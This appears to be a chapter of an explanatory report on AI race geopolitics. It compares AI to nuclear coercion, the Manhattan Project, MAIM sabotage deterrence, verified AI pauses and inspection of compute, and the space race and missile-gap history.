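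The nuclear states had only ten successes, which implies about 50 threats. Three of the ten came from one event, in which the United States, Britain and France all told Serbian forces to withdraw heavy artillery from around Sarajevo. Counting that event once lowers the success rate to about 17%. With so few cases, the difference between 20% and 32% could be due to chance, so the figures don't show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. They also don't show the large advantage one might expect nuclear weapons to give.

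Few of these threats mentioned nuclear weapons, so Sechser and Fuhrmann also examined 19 cases in which a state made a nuclear threat or put its nuclear forces on alert. A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly counts 10 of them as successes. Perkovich reports that Sechser and Fuhrmann consider none of the 10 clear-cut, because in each there is some doubt that nuclear weapons were why the other side gave in.

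Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, reached the opposite conclusion. He compared 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his 2018 book, reports that this side was over ten times as likely to achieve its basic goals.

Kroenig's explanation is that a crisis between nuclear states is a contest in running risks, and the side that would suffer less in a nuclear war can run more. Suppose winning a crisis is worth $g$ to a state, and nuclear war would cost it $c$. Holding firm, rather than backing down and getting nothing, is worthwhile as long as the risk of war is below

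$$\frac{g}{g+c}$$

If $g$ is 10 for both sides, and the first would lose 100 in a war and the second 200, the first can accept a risk of war of up to 9.1% and the second only 4.8%, so the first should win.

The difference nearly disappears when war would be a catastrophe for both sides. With losses of 1,000 and 1,100, the limits are 0.99% and 0.90%, and a small difference in how much each side cares about the dispute would matter more than the difference between their arsenals. This is roughly the traditional case against superiority, and Charles Glaser argues in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable that Kroenig has not overturned it.

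Kroenig thinks Sechser and Fuhrmann's data are flawed. In a blog post, Kroenig (2013) pointed out that some of their results suggest that military weakness helps a state coerce others, which he called bizarre. That would be strange if true, but by his own count, having nuclear weapons significantly reduced success in only 10 of 29 statistical models. Sechser and Fuhrmann's main claim was that nuclear weapons don't help, which is much less surprising.

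The two findings may also be compatible. Sechser and Fuhrmann measured whether demands backed by force succeeded, while Kroenig measured who won a crisis, and a state can win a crisis just by keeping what it has. His 52 pairings are all between nuclear-armed states, so none involves a nuclear monopoly, although Kroenig reports that the same pattern holds in a sample of all states. *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* adds that even among nuclear states, superiority is associated with victory only when the arsenals are of similar size. A state with a far smaller arsenal will usually give in before a crisis begins. If it doesn't, the issue probably threatens its existence, so it will take enormous risks.

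If that argument is right, a lopsided advantage may have its main effect in disputes that never become crises, and so would not appear in crisis statistics. Stalin's retreat over Japan in 1945 may be an example, but he may equally have retreated because he did not care much about the issue. A historian would need Soviet records to tell which.

Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, distrust this statistical approach. They argue that each crisis depended on particular people and accidents, and that the leaders involved found superiority either irrelevant or a source of dangerous pressure. Their reading of the records is a useful check on the statistics. But the records are also biased because, as Perkovich notes, leaders have become more inclined to play down their nuclear threats as the taboo against using the weapons has grown.

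For AI, the reasons nuclear threats fail matter more than how often they fail. According to Sechser and Fuhrmann, a threat works best when the state making it could take what it wants by force and would suffer little from carrying out the threat. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition. They destroy territory instead of capturing it, and a state that used them for gain would face worldwide outrage. An AI lead could meet the second condition, because cutting off a country's access to a model or disrupting its networks harms the attacker far less than launching a nuclear strike. The poor record of nuclear coercion is therefore weak evidence that AI coercion would fail, although nuclear-armed states could probably still resist it over vital interests, for the reasons Fearon gives. The record does undermine the claim that the bomb proves the first state to build a powerful technology can make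 others obey.

### Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI

The Manhattan Project put almost everything needed to build an atomic bomb under one army command. It spent about $2 billion (more than $30 billion in today's money), and most members of Congress who voted for the funds did not know their purpose. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak and told each of them only what their job required. It bought uranium from the Belgian Congo and borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury for its magnet coils. Private companies did much of the work, but as contractors. DuPont built and ran the government-owned reactors that made plutonium.

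The US government had to take charge of building the atomic bomb because nobody else would have paid for a weapon with no lawful private buyer. The materials were so scarce that only a state could commandeer them, and the war gave officials the authority to do it. Success was also easy to recognise, since the bomb would either explode or not.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The top one was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members voted for the report.

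The recommendation includes two specific steps. Congress would authorise and fund multiyear government contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Secretary of Defense would also give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement, which makes suppliers fill those orders first. These steps would centralise some of the funding and the claim on materials, but they would not put the researchers under one command, impose secrecy or transfer ownership of the laboratories. The plan is closer to a very large purchasing programme than to the Manhattan Project.

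A true state project could guard model weights more closely than companies do, and it would end the rivalry that gives American companies a reason to cut corners on safety. It could also slow down without losing customers to a domestic competitor. The commission would keep the companies separate and have them race, so its version would lose most of these benefits.

Any such project might provoke the rival it was meant to beat. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign, at least in public, that China is racing to build superintelligence, but warn that it may feel compelled to if the United States insists that a race is under way. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that there is a race. China could be working in secret, and its companies are only months behind. The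 objection still holds if China would try harder in response to an American crash programme, as the Soviet Union did after Hiroshima.

The history of the Manhattan Project also supports this worry. American and British scientists had feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission found that the German programme was nowhere near one, but the Manhattan Project carried on. The people running a large project may not stop when the reason for starting it has gone.

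Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, uses a thought experiment to raise a further objection, the concentration of power. If AGI would give its owner almost unlimited power, racing for it makes little sense, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with it. If AGI would be much less powerful, the case for an emergency project is weaker. This leaves room for a middle view, in which AGI is important enough to justify a government project but not powerful enough to make that project a danger to the country's own citizens. Supporters have to explain why they expect AI to stay in that range.

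Companies already have the resources a government would offer them. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, puts the industry's planned capital spending at up to $9 trillion over five years, more than 200 times the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. He also notes that CAISI, the government's AI testing body, has a budget of $10 million, less than the pay of one senior researcher at a top laboratory. There are only hundreds of elite engineers and data scientists, and Ferguson says Demis Hassabis, who sold DeepMind to Google, might have been the Oppenheimer of a modern Manhattan Project. A state project would have to recruit such people from the companies or work through the companies, and a clumsy takeover could slow down the research it was meant to speed up.

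Government could still help with things money doesn't easily buy, such as permits, electricity and protection from foreign spies, without running the research itself.

### Where AI differs from the bomb

The United States had two atomic bombs at the end of 1945, and neither could help build a third. Each new bomb needed more uranium or plutonium, so the arsenal grew only as fast as the factories could supply it. AI systems help build their successors, so a lead in AI could grow in a way that the atomic monopoly never did. This is the strongest reason to think that being first might matter more with AI, provided the returns to research effort are high enough and rivals don't copy too quickly. The possibility of a growing lead gives governments a stronger motive to control AI research, and also makes it more dangerous for one group of officials to control it.

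An AI leader could also use its advantage almost as soon as a model is finished, at least for work done on computers. Two years after Hiroshima, the United States still had only 13 warheads, whereas a developer can run a new model on all its chips within days.

Commercial use of AI can increase or reduce a country's leverage. Nobody outside the armed forces depended on the atomic bomb, so the United States could not gain influence by withholding it. A country whose companies supply AI to the world can threaten to cut off access, and the American order of June 2026 did cut off foreign users for 18 days. But the threat works only if customers have nothing nearly as good to switch to, and Chinese open-weight models are good enough for many purposes. Selling AI also lets rivals train their own models on its outputs, which is called distillation.

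Commercial use is mostly an obstacle for a state project. The army could keep plutonium production secret because it had no customers. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, point out that nuclear technology has a narrow and visible set of facilities, while civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. A government that wanted to take control of military AI would therefore have to take over or duplicate much of the commercial industry.

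Copying an AI model is much easier than copying a bomb. Soviet spies stole American designs, but the Soviet Union still had to mine uranium and build reactors. A thief who steals model weights has the working product and needs only enough chips to run it. An AI monopoly would therefore probably be shorter than the atomic one. The risk of theft is an argument for much tighter security, which a state project might provide. But putting all the best work in one project would also give spies a single target, and spies did get into the Manhattan Project.

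Finally, no event in AI is as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion. Hiroshima showed every government what the bomb could do, and the Soviet test of 1949 showed that the monopoly was over. There may be no such signal in AI, which would prolong the uncertainty that worries Kreps. A leader would find it hard to exploit a monopoly that it couldn't demonstrate, and a demonstration could help rivals copy the technology. Rivals also couldn't tell when they had caught up.

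A state project would also lack a clear goal. The commission defines AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive fields, and adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that matched an ordinary person at everything would meet only the first part of that definition. Meeting the second part may take years longer, or only months if research speeds up. Congress could fund a race to AGI without knowing which of these two levels counts as winning.

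## The nuclear comparison: deterrence and verified limits

The Soviet nuclear test of 1949 ended the US monopoly on the bomb. To manage the threat from each other's weapons, the superpowers relied partly on mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side could suffer a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker. They also turned to arms control, which began with limits on testing in the 1960s and later stationed inspectors at the gates of one missile factory in each country. People have proposed AI versions of both deterrence and arms control.

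### A threat to sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival project that makes a bid for AI dominance. States have a reason to stop such a project before it succeeds, because a rival could use sole control of a superintelligence to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. The expectation of sabotage should therefore deter governments from making such a bid.

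Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that this threat already exists, whether or not any government makes it a policy. To make it safer, they want governments to tell each other which projects they would act against, start with minor interference before anything worse, build data centres far from cities, and eventually let each other inspect them.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | To destroy the attacker's society | To disable the rival's AI project |
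| When it acts | After a nuclear attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What evidence it acts on | Missile launches and explosions | Estimates of how far the rival's research has got |
| Whether the victim must know who did it | Yes | No |

Critics say that MAIM fails the tests of nuclear deterrence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that it was never meant to pass them, because it works by preemption, like American action against Iran's nuclear programme. This comparison leaves out the important fact that Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both do.

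The most important difference is timing. Under MAD, a state with submarines at sea can wait until it is certain because it will still be able to retaliate, but a state that waits that long under MAIM may find its rival too strong to sabotage, so it has to act on weaker evidence. Michael Mazarr of RAND makes a similar point in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He writes that the Cold War did not lead to direct war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first a standing policy.

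In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps and gives each a rough probability, taking the United States as the leader. First, China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%). China then carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%). Finally, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But the second step already includes the six-month delay, so these numbers imply a 42% chance of a delay and a 25% chance that the United States also backs down. All three probabilities are guesses, but they show how someone can find each step likely and still expect the full prediction to fail.

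Whether the threat could work in practice depends on what rivals can see, what they agree to forbid, how much damage sabotage would do, and whether the conflict would stay limited.

### What a rival can see

Data centres, chips and power supplies are fairly easy to watch. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits, argues that they are poor evidence of progress, because better algorithms or more efficient use of data can matter just as much and leave few visible signs. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American policymakers said it had surprised them. A government also has to follow many laboratories, at least a dozen in the United States alone, and its rival may be feeding it false information.

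False alarms and missed threats are both dangerous. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, take this for a superintelligence project, and sabotage it. It might also fail to notice a new kind of model and respond too late.

Even a good warning system would give false alarms. Suppose a government reviews the evidence on its rival every month and has a 2% chance each time of wrongly concluding that it must act. Over three years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 52%. If two rivals watch each other this way, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 77%. Demanding stronger evidence would reduce false alarms, but each government would miss more real threats.

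Automating AI research makes AI development harder to monitor. From above, a data centre running automated researchers looks the same as one running chatbots. *Superintelligence Strategy* also suggested monitoring the professional activities of a rival's AI scientists, but automation leaves fewer scientists to monitor.

Spies could learn what the chips are doing, but a spy who can watch an automated researcher at work may also be able to steal it. One policy Delaney lists for people who favour MAIM is that companies should forgo the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see what they are doing. This would have been risky when the weights were those of a chatbot, and it is much worse when a thief would get an automated researcher. On the other hand, a rival that expects to steal the model has less reason to destroy it.

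Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but say it would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. States would be afraid in any such race, but adopting a policy of acting on that fear is a choice, and it makes each misreading more dangerous.

### What to forbid

MAIM needs red lines, meaning thresholds that would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja's main proposed red line is fully autonomous AI research, or recursive self-improvement, which they call an "intelligence recursion". They think a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation by themselves would clearly justify disruption.

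*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that this line is blurred and comes very late. Automation increases gradually, so a state can approach the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Claude's share of Anthropic's research had reached about a quarter by August 2026, and it is hard to say what percentage should have alarmed China's military.

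Developers also can't easily stay away from the threshold by avoiding research on self-improvement. A model trained to be excellent at programming will be better at AI research too, and developers can't predict how much better. They can also improve a model considerably after its main training run, so a model that was below the threshold when inspectors tested it may later cross it.

MIRI also finds the plan for inspections circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat. They could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to AI, which would be much closer to ordinary blackmail. MIRI would rather set the limit far earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Inspectors could detect violations of such a limit, but it would also rule out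 a great deal of useful AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still restrain people. The comparison with the grid is weaker than it looks, because AI companies make money by automating more and more of their own work, while no company makes money by moving gradually closer to attacking a power grid.

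### What sabotage would achieve

Hendrycks and Khoja have good reasons to think that AI projects are vulnerable. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to bury. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for the best hardware is fragile. Protecting all this would take time and money away from research.

But being able to damage a project doesn't mean being able to stop it. Developers watch training closely and can return to an earlier saved copy if something goes wrong. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In war games, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed both projects, but MIRI had not seen a game in which it stopped either. A few games are weak evidence, since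 the result depends on what the organisers assume about sabotage.

A delay may not be enough to deter anyone. Suppose success is worth 100 to a state, and the project costs 10 whether or not it succeeds. The state will go ahead unless sabotage has more than a 90% chance of making the project fail. If the saboteur can also inflict a punishment worth 40 whenever the project fails, a chance of about 64% is enough to deter the state. This is why MIRI expects MAIM to drift from disabling projects towards punishing countries, which is far more likely to lead to war. Cautious leaders might give up even if sabotage were less likely to work, but leaders who believed that second place meant subjugation would go ahead even if it were more likely to.

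In the RAND critique that Hendrycks and Khoja answer, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr note that a state that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even against a state determined to continue. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, might switch to less dangerous methods, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring each warning. This defence is reasonable, but it gives up a good deal, because the original promise was that nobody would dare to try.

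### Whether it would stay limited

Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, according to the RAND critique. It also warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's research in near paranoia. Anyone who expected superintelligence to make them safe from attack would also have a reason to hurry through the dangerous period before reaching it.

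Hendrycks and Khoja regard a bid for total dominance as aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's work, so in their view a graduated response is safer than none. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford, also starts from the parallel with nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney objected that states could not reliably trace an attack, but Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't require tracing, since the risk of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur.

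That answer works for deterrence but creates a problem for escalation. The early steps of the escalation ladder are minor attacks meant to warn a rival that it has gone too far, so the rival needs to know who attacked. If an American training run failed and the United States could not tell whether China, Russia or a faulty cable was the cause, it would not know whose demand to consider and might retaliate against the wrong country.

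Covert interference with AI projects seems quite likely, because intelligence agencies do such things anyway. The claim that it would create a stable system of deterrence is much weaker.

### Warning time

A red line is useful only if a government has time to act after its rival crosses it. David Abecassis, another critic, argued that recursive self-improvement might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursive self-improvement to superintelligence at months to years, which they consider plenty of time to act. The frictions described at the start, especially long training runs and the shortage of chips for experiments, also make months more plausible than days.

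Even a few months may be too little time to respond. Suppose that, at today's pace of research, it would take two years to get from a red line to the capability that a rival fears. The rival would have one year to respond if research went twice as fast, and about ten weeks if it went ten times as fast. In the second case, a government that needs three months to detect the change, convince itself and decide would be too late.

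If AI research ran at ten times today's pace, a government that wanted three months of warning would have to draw the line 30 months of present-day progress ahead of the danger. The warning would be shorter than three months if the pace kept rising after a rival crossed the line. Work forbidden that early may look like ordinary commercial activity, and a rival has little reason to give it up. Faster research thus pushes states towards acting on earlier and weaker signs, which makes false alarms more likely.

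Mazarr doubts that such a cliff exists. He expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with no single moment that gives anyone absolute power. He proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the United States would improve its intelligence gathering, keep up in AI, and prepare society for disruption. If progress is as gradual as Mazarr thinks, MAIM is unnecessary as well as dangerous. But he concedes that a single, profound threshold would change his assessment. The evidence on returns to research effort can't rule out such a threshold.

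### Whether self-interest favours a moratorium

The alternative to threatening a rival's project is to agree with the rival on limits. The historian Niall Ferguson uses Cold War history to argue for such an agreement. Henry Kissinger argued in 1957 that a threat to use strategic nuclear weapons carried such a risk of Armageddon that nobody would believe it. After the Cuban Missile Crisis nearly proved fatal in 1962, the superpowers moved towards treaties on testing, proliferation and the size of arsenals. Ferguson wants a similar détente soon, based on AI arms control. He thinks less competition between the superpowers would also reduce American companies' need for what he calls mafia-like behaviour.

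Kissinger's point applies to MAIM too, since a threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres is hard to believe. The Cold War détente followed a crisis that frightened the American and Soviet governments at the same time, and Ferguson sees little sign of an AI agreement between the United States and China. The usual objection to such an agreement is that each state would gain by cheating, so each will race whatever the other does.

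In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to test this objection. Two states, a leader and a follower, each choose once between racing and pausing. If the winner keeps control of its superintelligence, it gets 1 and the loser gets $1-W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when $W$ is 1. If the winner loses control, both states get $-C$. In the model, a winner that paused has no risk of losing control, while one that raced has a 15% risk, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers.

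Racing improves a state's odds of winning but brings that 15% risk. If the rival pauses, a state does best to pause as well when

$$C \geq \frac{W}{1-s}\,(1-e^{-B})\,q - 1$$

Here $s$ is the safety of racing, 0.85, and $q$ is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. $B$ is $(1-s)/\sigma$ and measures how much racing helps, where a larger $\sigma$ means that luck counts for more. If the rival races, a state still does best to pause when

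$$C \geq \frac{sW}{1-s}\,(e^{B}-1)\,q - 1$$

With $W = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, these formulas give the following results.

| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Both race | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $C$ below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
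| 90% | below 1.0 | never | 1.0 to 3.7 | above 3.7 |

For evenly matched states, a joint pause becomes possible once each government thinks that losing control would be worse than defeat by at least 1.6 times the gap between defeat and victory. A government that regards extinction as only slightly worse than subjugation will race. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the threshold falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling $\sigma$ has about the same effect. Roussel and colleagues describe $\sigma$ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always builds it in their formulas, so $\sigma$ measures uncertainty about who wins.

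A bigger problem is that the model's "pause" is closer to careful development than to a moratorium. When both states pause, one of them still goes on to win. When only one pauses, it still has an 18% chance of beating an equally matched rival that is racing.

Suppose instead that pausing means stopping, so a state that stops alone is certain to lose everything. Stopping alone then makes nobody safer, because the rival takes the same 15% risk, so no value of $C$ justifies it. The two states might still agree to stop together. If each values the present balance at half as much as a safe win, neither gains by breaking the agreement once $C$ is above about 2.3. But each would start again if it learned that the other had, so the agreement depends on whether each would find out.

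The model's optimistic result therefore holds only in part. Self-interest can favour a moratorium that states can verify, but never an unverified promise to stop. RAND has published a comparable model in which states weigh the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They cite open letters, polls in which around 60% of Americans expressed concern, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and President Biden's executive order on AI that year. These show growing worry among experts and the public, mostly in the West. They are weaker evidence of what decision-makers think, since President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The model also leaves out third countries, repeated choices and each side's doubts about how far ahead it is.

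### The Baruch Plan and the INF Treaty

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed because countries disagreed about the order of the steps. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, starting with the uranium mines. American advisers had concluded earlier that year that inspection alone could not police national nuclear industries, because the same plants could produce material for power stations or bombs. Under Baruch's plan, no country could veto punishing a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

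The Soviet Union wanted to reverse this order by banning the bomb and destroying existing weapons before introducing controls. The American order would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and abandon its programme while the United States still had a monopoly. Under the Soviet order, the United States would have disarmed without knowing whether anyone else was building a bomb. This was a commitment problem, and neither government would go first. The commission approved the American plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. Stalin was already pursuing his own bomb and might have refused any plan.

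An AI pause would be easier to arrange than nuclear disarmament in one way, because two countries can stop training on the same day without destroying anything. But a pause would keep China, the follower, behind for as long as it lasted. China might accept that if it expected the gap to grow otherwise, but it would be foolish to accept if it expected to catch up within months.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty showed what inspection could achieve. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each side declared how many missiles it had and where. Inspectors then checked the declarations, watched the destruction and confirmed that bases had closed. For 13 years, each side could also demand inspections at short notice, up to 20 a year at first.

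Inspectors lived outside one missile plant in each country and monitored what came out. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk still made the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20. The Americans therefore installed an X-ray machine to examine large containers as they left. The scan had to show which missile was inside without revealing how the Soviet Union built it.

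An AI agreement would face a harder version of the same task, because permitted and forbidden activities could take place on the same chips an hour apart. The INF Treaty also had the advantage of banning a whole class of weapons, so a single missile found after the deadline proved a violation. Even so, the treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of testing a banned cruise missile.

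### What a verified pause would need

In June 2026, Anthropic cited the INF Treaty as evidence that verification is possible in principle, but warned that such systems took decades to build and that there will not be that much time with AI. It said a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. A single laboratory could pause immediately, but this would mainly change which laboratory led.

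Scientific American found the proposal short on specifics. Anthropic's role as its source is also a problem. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions reports that the company had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether such work would stop during a pause, and how they would know.

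Anthropic gives three reasons why AI is harder to verify than missiles. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, their inputs have many ordinary uses, and whoever secretly continues could take the lead. A frontier data centre is large and conspicuous, but it is easy to hide what the chips inside it are doing.

Research automation makes cheating more tempting. If secret research went ten times as fast as today's, monthly inspections could miss ten months of progress at today's pace. Better software also shrinks the facility a cheater would need. Training efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 16,000 in a year and 2,500 in two. An agreement that only limited the size of training runs would have to cut its limit to about a sixth every year. The agreement could also try to stop the research,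 but small experiments are the easiest part to hide.

### What inspectors could check

Verification would probably start with the chips. Few factories can make the most advanced ones, so an agreement could require each chip to be tracked from the factory to its owner. A trusted computer could also check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This would reveal whether an owner had shipped chips to another continent, but not what the chips compute.

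At a declared data centre, the operator could keep a sealed record of the work, and inspectors could rerun a random sample and check that the results match. If the operator had falsified 1% of the entries, rerunning 300 randomly chosen entries would expose at least one false one about 95% of the time. The method depends on the record covering every chip in the building. Inspectors would have to confirm that in person or with tamper-proof equipment, without exposing the operator's trade secrets.

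Neither method finds undeclared chips. To find those, a government would need intelligence, including satellite images, power and purchasing records, spies and informants. A secret facility with 100,000 chips would be much easier to notice than one with 2,500, because it would need far more electricity. Intelligence would therefore work best early in a pause and get worse as improved software allowed the same work to be done with fewer chips.

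Most of this is at an early stage, as IFP's recommendations show. IFP wants CAISI and industry to form a consortium that would build prototypes, set up hardware to test them, run prize competitions and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. It also calls for research programmes at two federal science agencies, and for intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor computing power without the other side's cooperation. Hendrycks and Khoja described the research in 2025 as early but promising. A month earlier, AI Frontiers had objected that tools that did not yet exist might arrive after AI had passed the critical thresholds.

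Some preparations for an AI race would also make a later agreement harder to verify. Mazarr's plan for resilience includes hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of the American AI industry so that a first strike can't destroy it. These measures fit Frelinger and Mueller's strategy too, and they make sabotage less tempting, but hiding and dispersing the industry makes it much harder to inspect. A government that wants both resilience and the option of an agreement could disperse its data centres and still declare every one, as the superpowers did with their missiles in 1987. But the declaration would give its rival a list of targets in exchange for the right to inspect.

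## The comparison with the space race

The space race began in 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and peaked in 1969, when American astronauts landed on the Moon. The two countries also signed a treaty on conduct in space during those years, so people who want to win an AI race and people who want to call it off can both cite this history. The comparison is older than today's chatbots. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a sponsored article in The Atlantic, prompted by China's 2017 national AI plan, in which a defence contractor and a think tank predicted a contest at least as consequential as the space race.

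### Sputnik and the missile gap

Sputnik weighed 184 pounds and did little except transmit radio beeps, but a rocket that could put it into orbit might also be able to carry a bomb to an American city. The U.S. Information Agency's *Impact of US and Soviet Space Programs on World Opinion* (1959) reported that foreign audiences equated success in space with military power, and that Sputnik had seemed to close the gap between the superpowers "at one stride".

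President Eisenhower was reluctant to spend heavily on catching up. According to NASA's history of the period, he told congressional leaders in February 1958 that he would rather have a good Redstone missile than hit the Moon, because "we didn't have any enemies on the moon". That same week the Pentagon set up ARPA, an agency for advanced research. NASA opened on 1 October, less than a year after Sputnik, with about 8,200 staff and a budget of roughly $340 million. All but about 240 of the staff came from an existing aeronautics committee, so the government mostly responded to the alarm by giving an old organisation a new purpose and much more money.

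Schools also gained, because an education funding bill was ready. The U.S. Senate's *Sputnik Spurs Passage of the National Defense Education Act* describes how Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate's education committee, wrote to its chairman on the day Sputnik first orbited. The Senate had passed education funding in each of the previous three Congresses, but every bill had died in the House. McClure suggested calling the next one a defence bill. It passed in 1958 and brought science teaching more than a billion dollars, according to the public broadcaster WVIA (2007). The case closely fits Kingdon's account of focusing events, since Sputnik was not evidence that federal money would improve schools.

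The alarm also led many Americans to believe in a "missile gap", a growing Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles that never existed. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* reports that in late 1957 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 100 such missiles by 1960, and Air Force intelligence expected 500. By early 1960 the CIA had cut its forecast for the end of that year to 36, and the Soviet Union had deployed two.

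Much of the error came from politicians comparing analysts' estimates of how many missiles the Soviet Union could build with the number the United States planned to build. Countries usually build far fewer missiles than they could. The Air Force benefited from high estimates, and so did John F. Kennedy, who used them in his 1960 presidential campaign. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed it. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, later called the missile gap a myth that "did great harm", in a recording quoted in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

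Estimates of a rival's AI progress are prone to the same errors. One is to treat a calculation of what Chinese developers could train with all the chips they might obtain as a forecast of what they will train. Companies also have reasons to play up the threat. Lawfare describes how opponents of state AI laws in the United States used the race with China to argue for a ten-year ban on such laws. They may have believed the argument, but that doesn't make it accurate, since the Air Force probably believed its numbers too.

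The CIA explains in *What was the Missile Gap?* that satellite photographs eventually gave it a more accurate count of Soviet missiles. Outsiders have no comparable way to observe the research inside an AI company, so a false belief that a rival had or had not automated its research could last longer than belief in the missile gap did.

### DeepSeek's "Sputnik moment"

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. *The real DeepSeek revelation* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, was already calling DeepSeek's success the AI industry's "Sputnik moment". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used the same phrase about R1 on 26 January. The next day, American shares lost more than $1 trillion, and President Trump called DeepSeek's rise "a wake-up call for our industries".

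Lehane wanted the United States to attract more investment in AI, but DeepSeek had made investors worry that if a good model could be this cheap, the billions already going into data centres were a waste. Albergotti thought the panic absurd, because researchers had admired DeepSeek for most of a year and expected large gains in efficiency. Specialists had also been less surprised than the public by Sputnik.

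People who used the comparison approvingly often had a financial stake in the outcome. *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (Rampell, 2025) credited the Sputnik moment with starting decades of American dominance in science and engineering. Rampell works at Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies.

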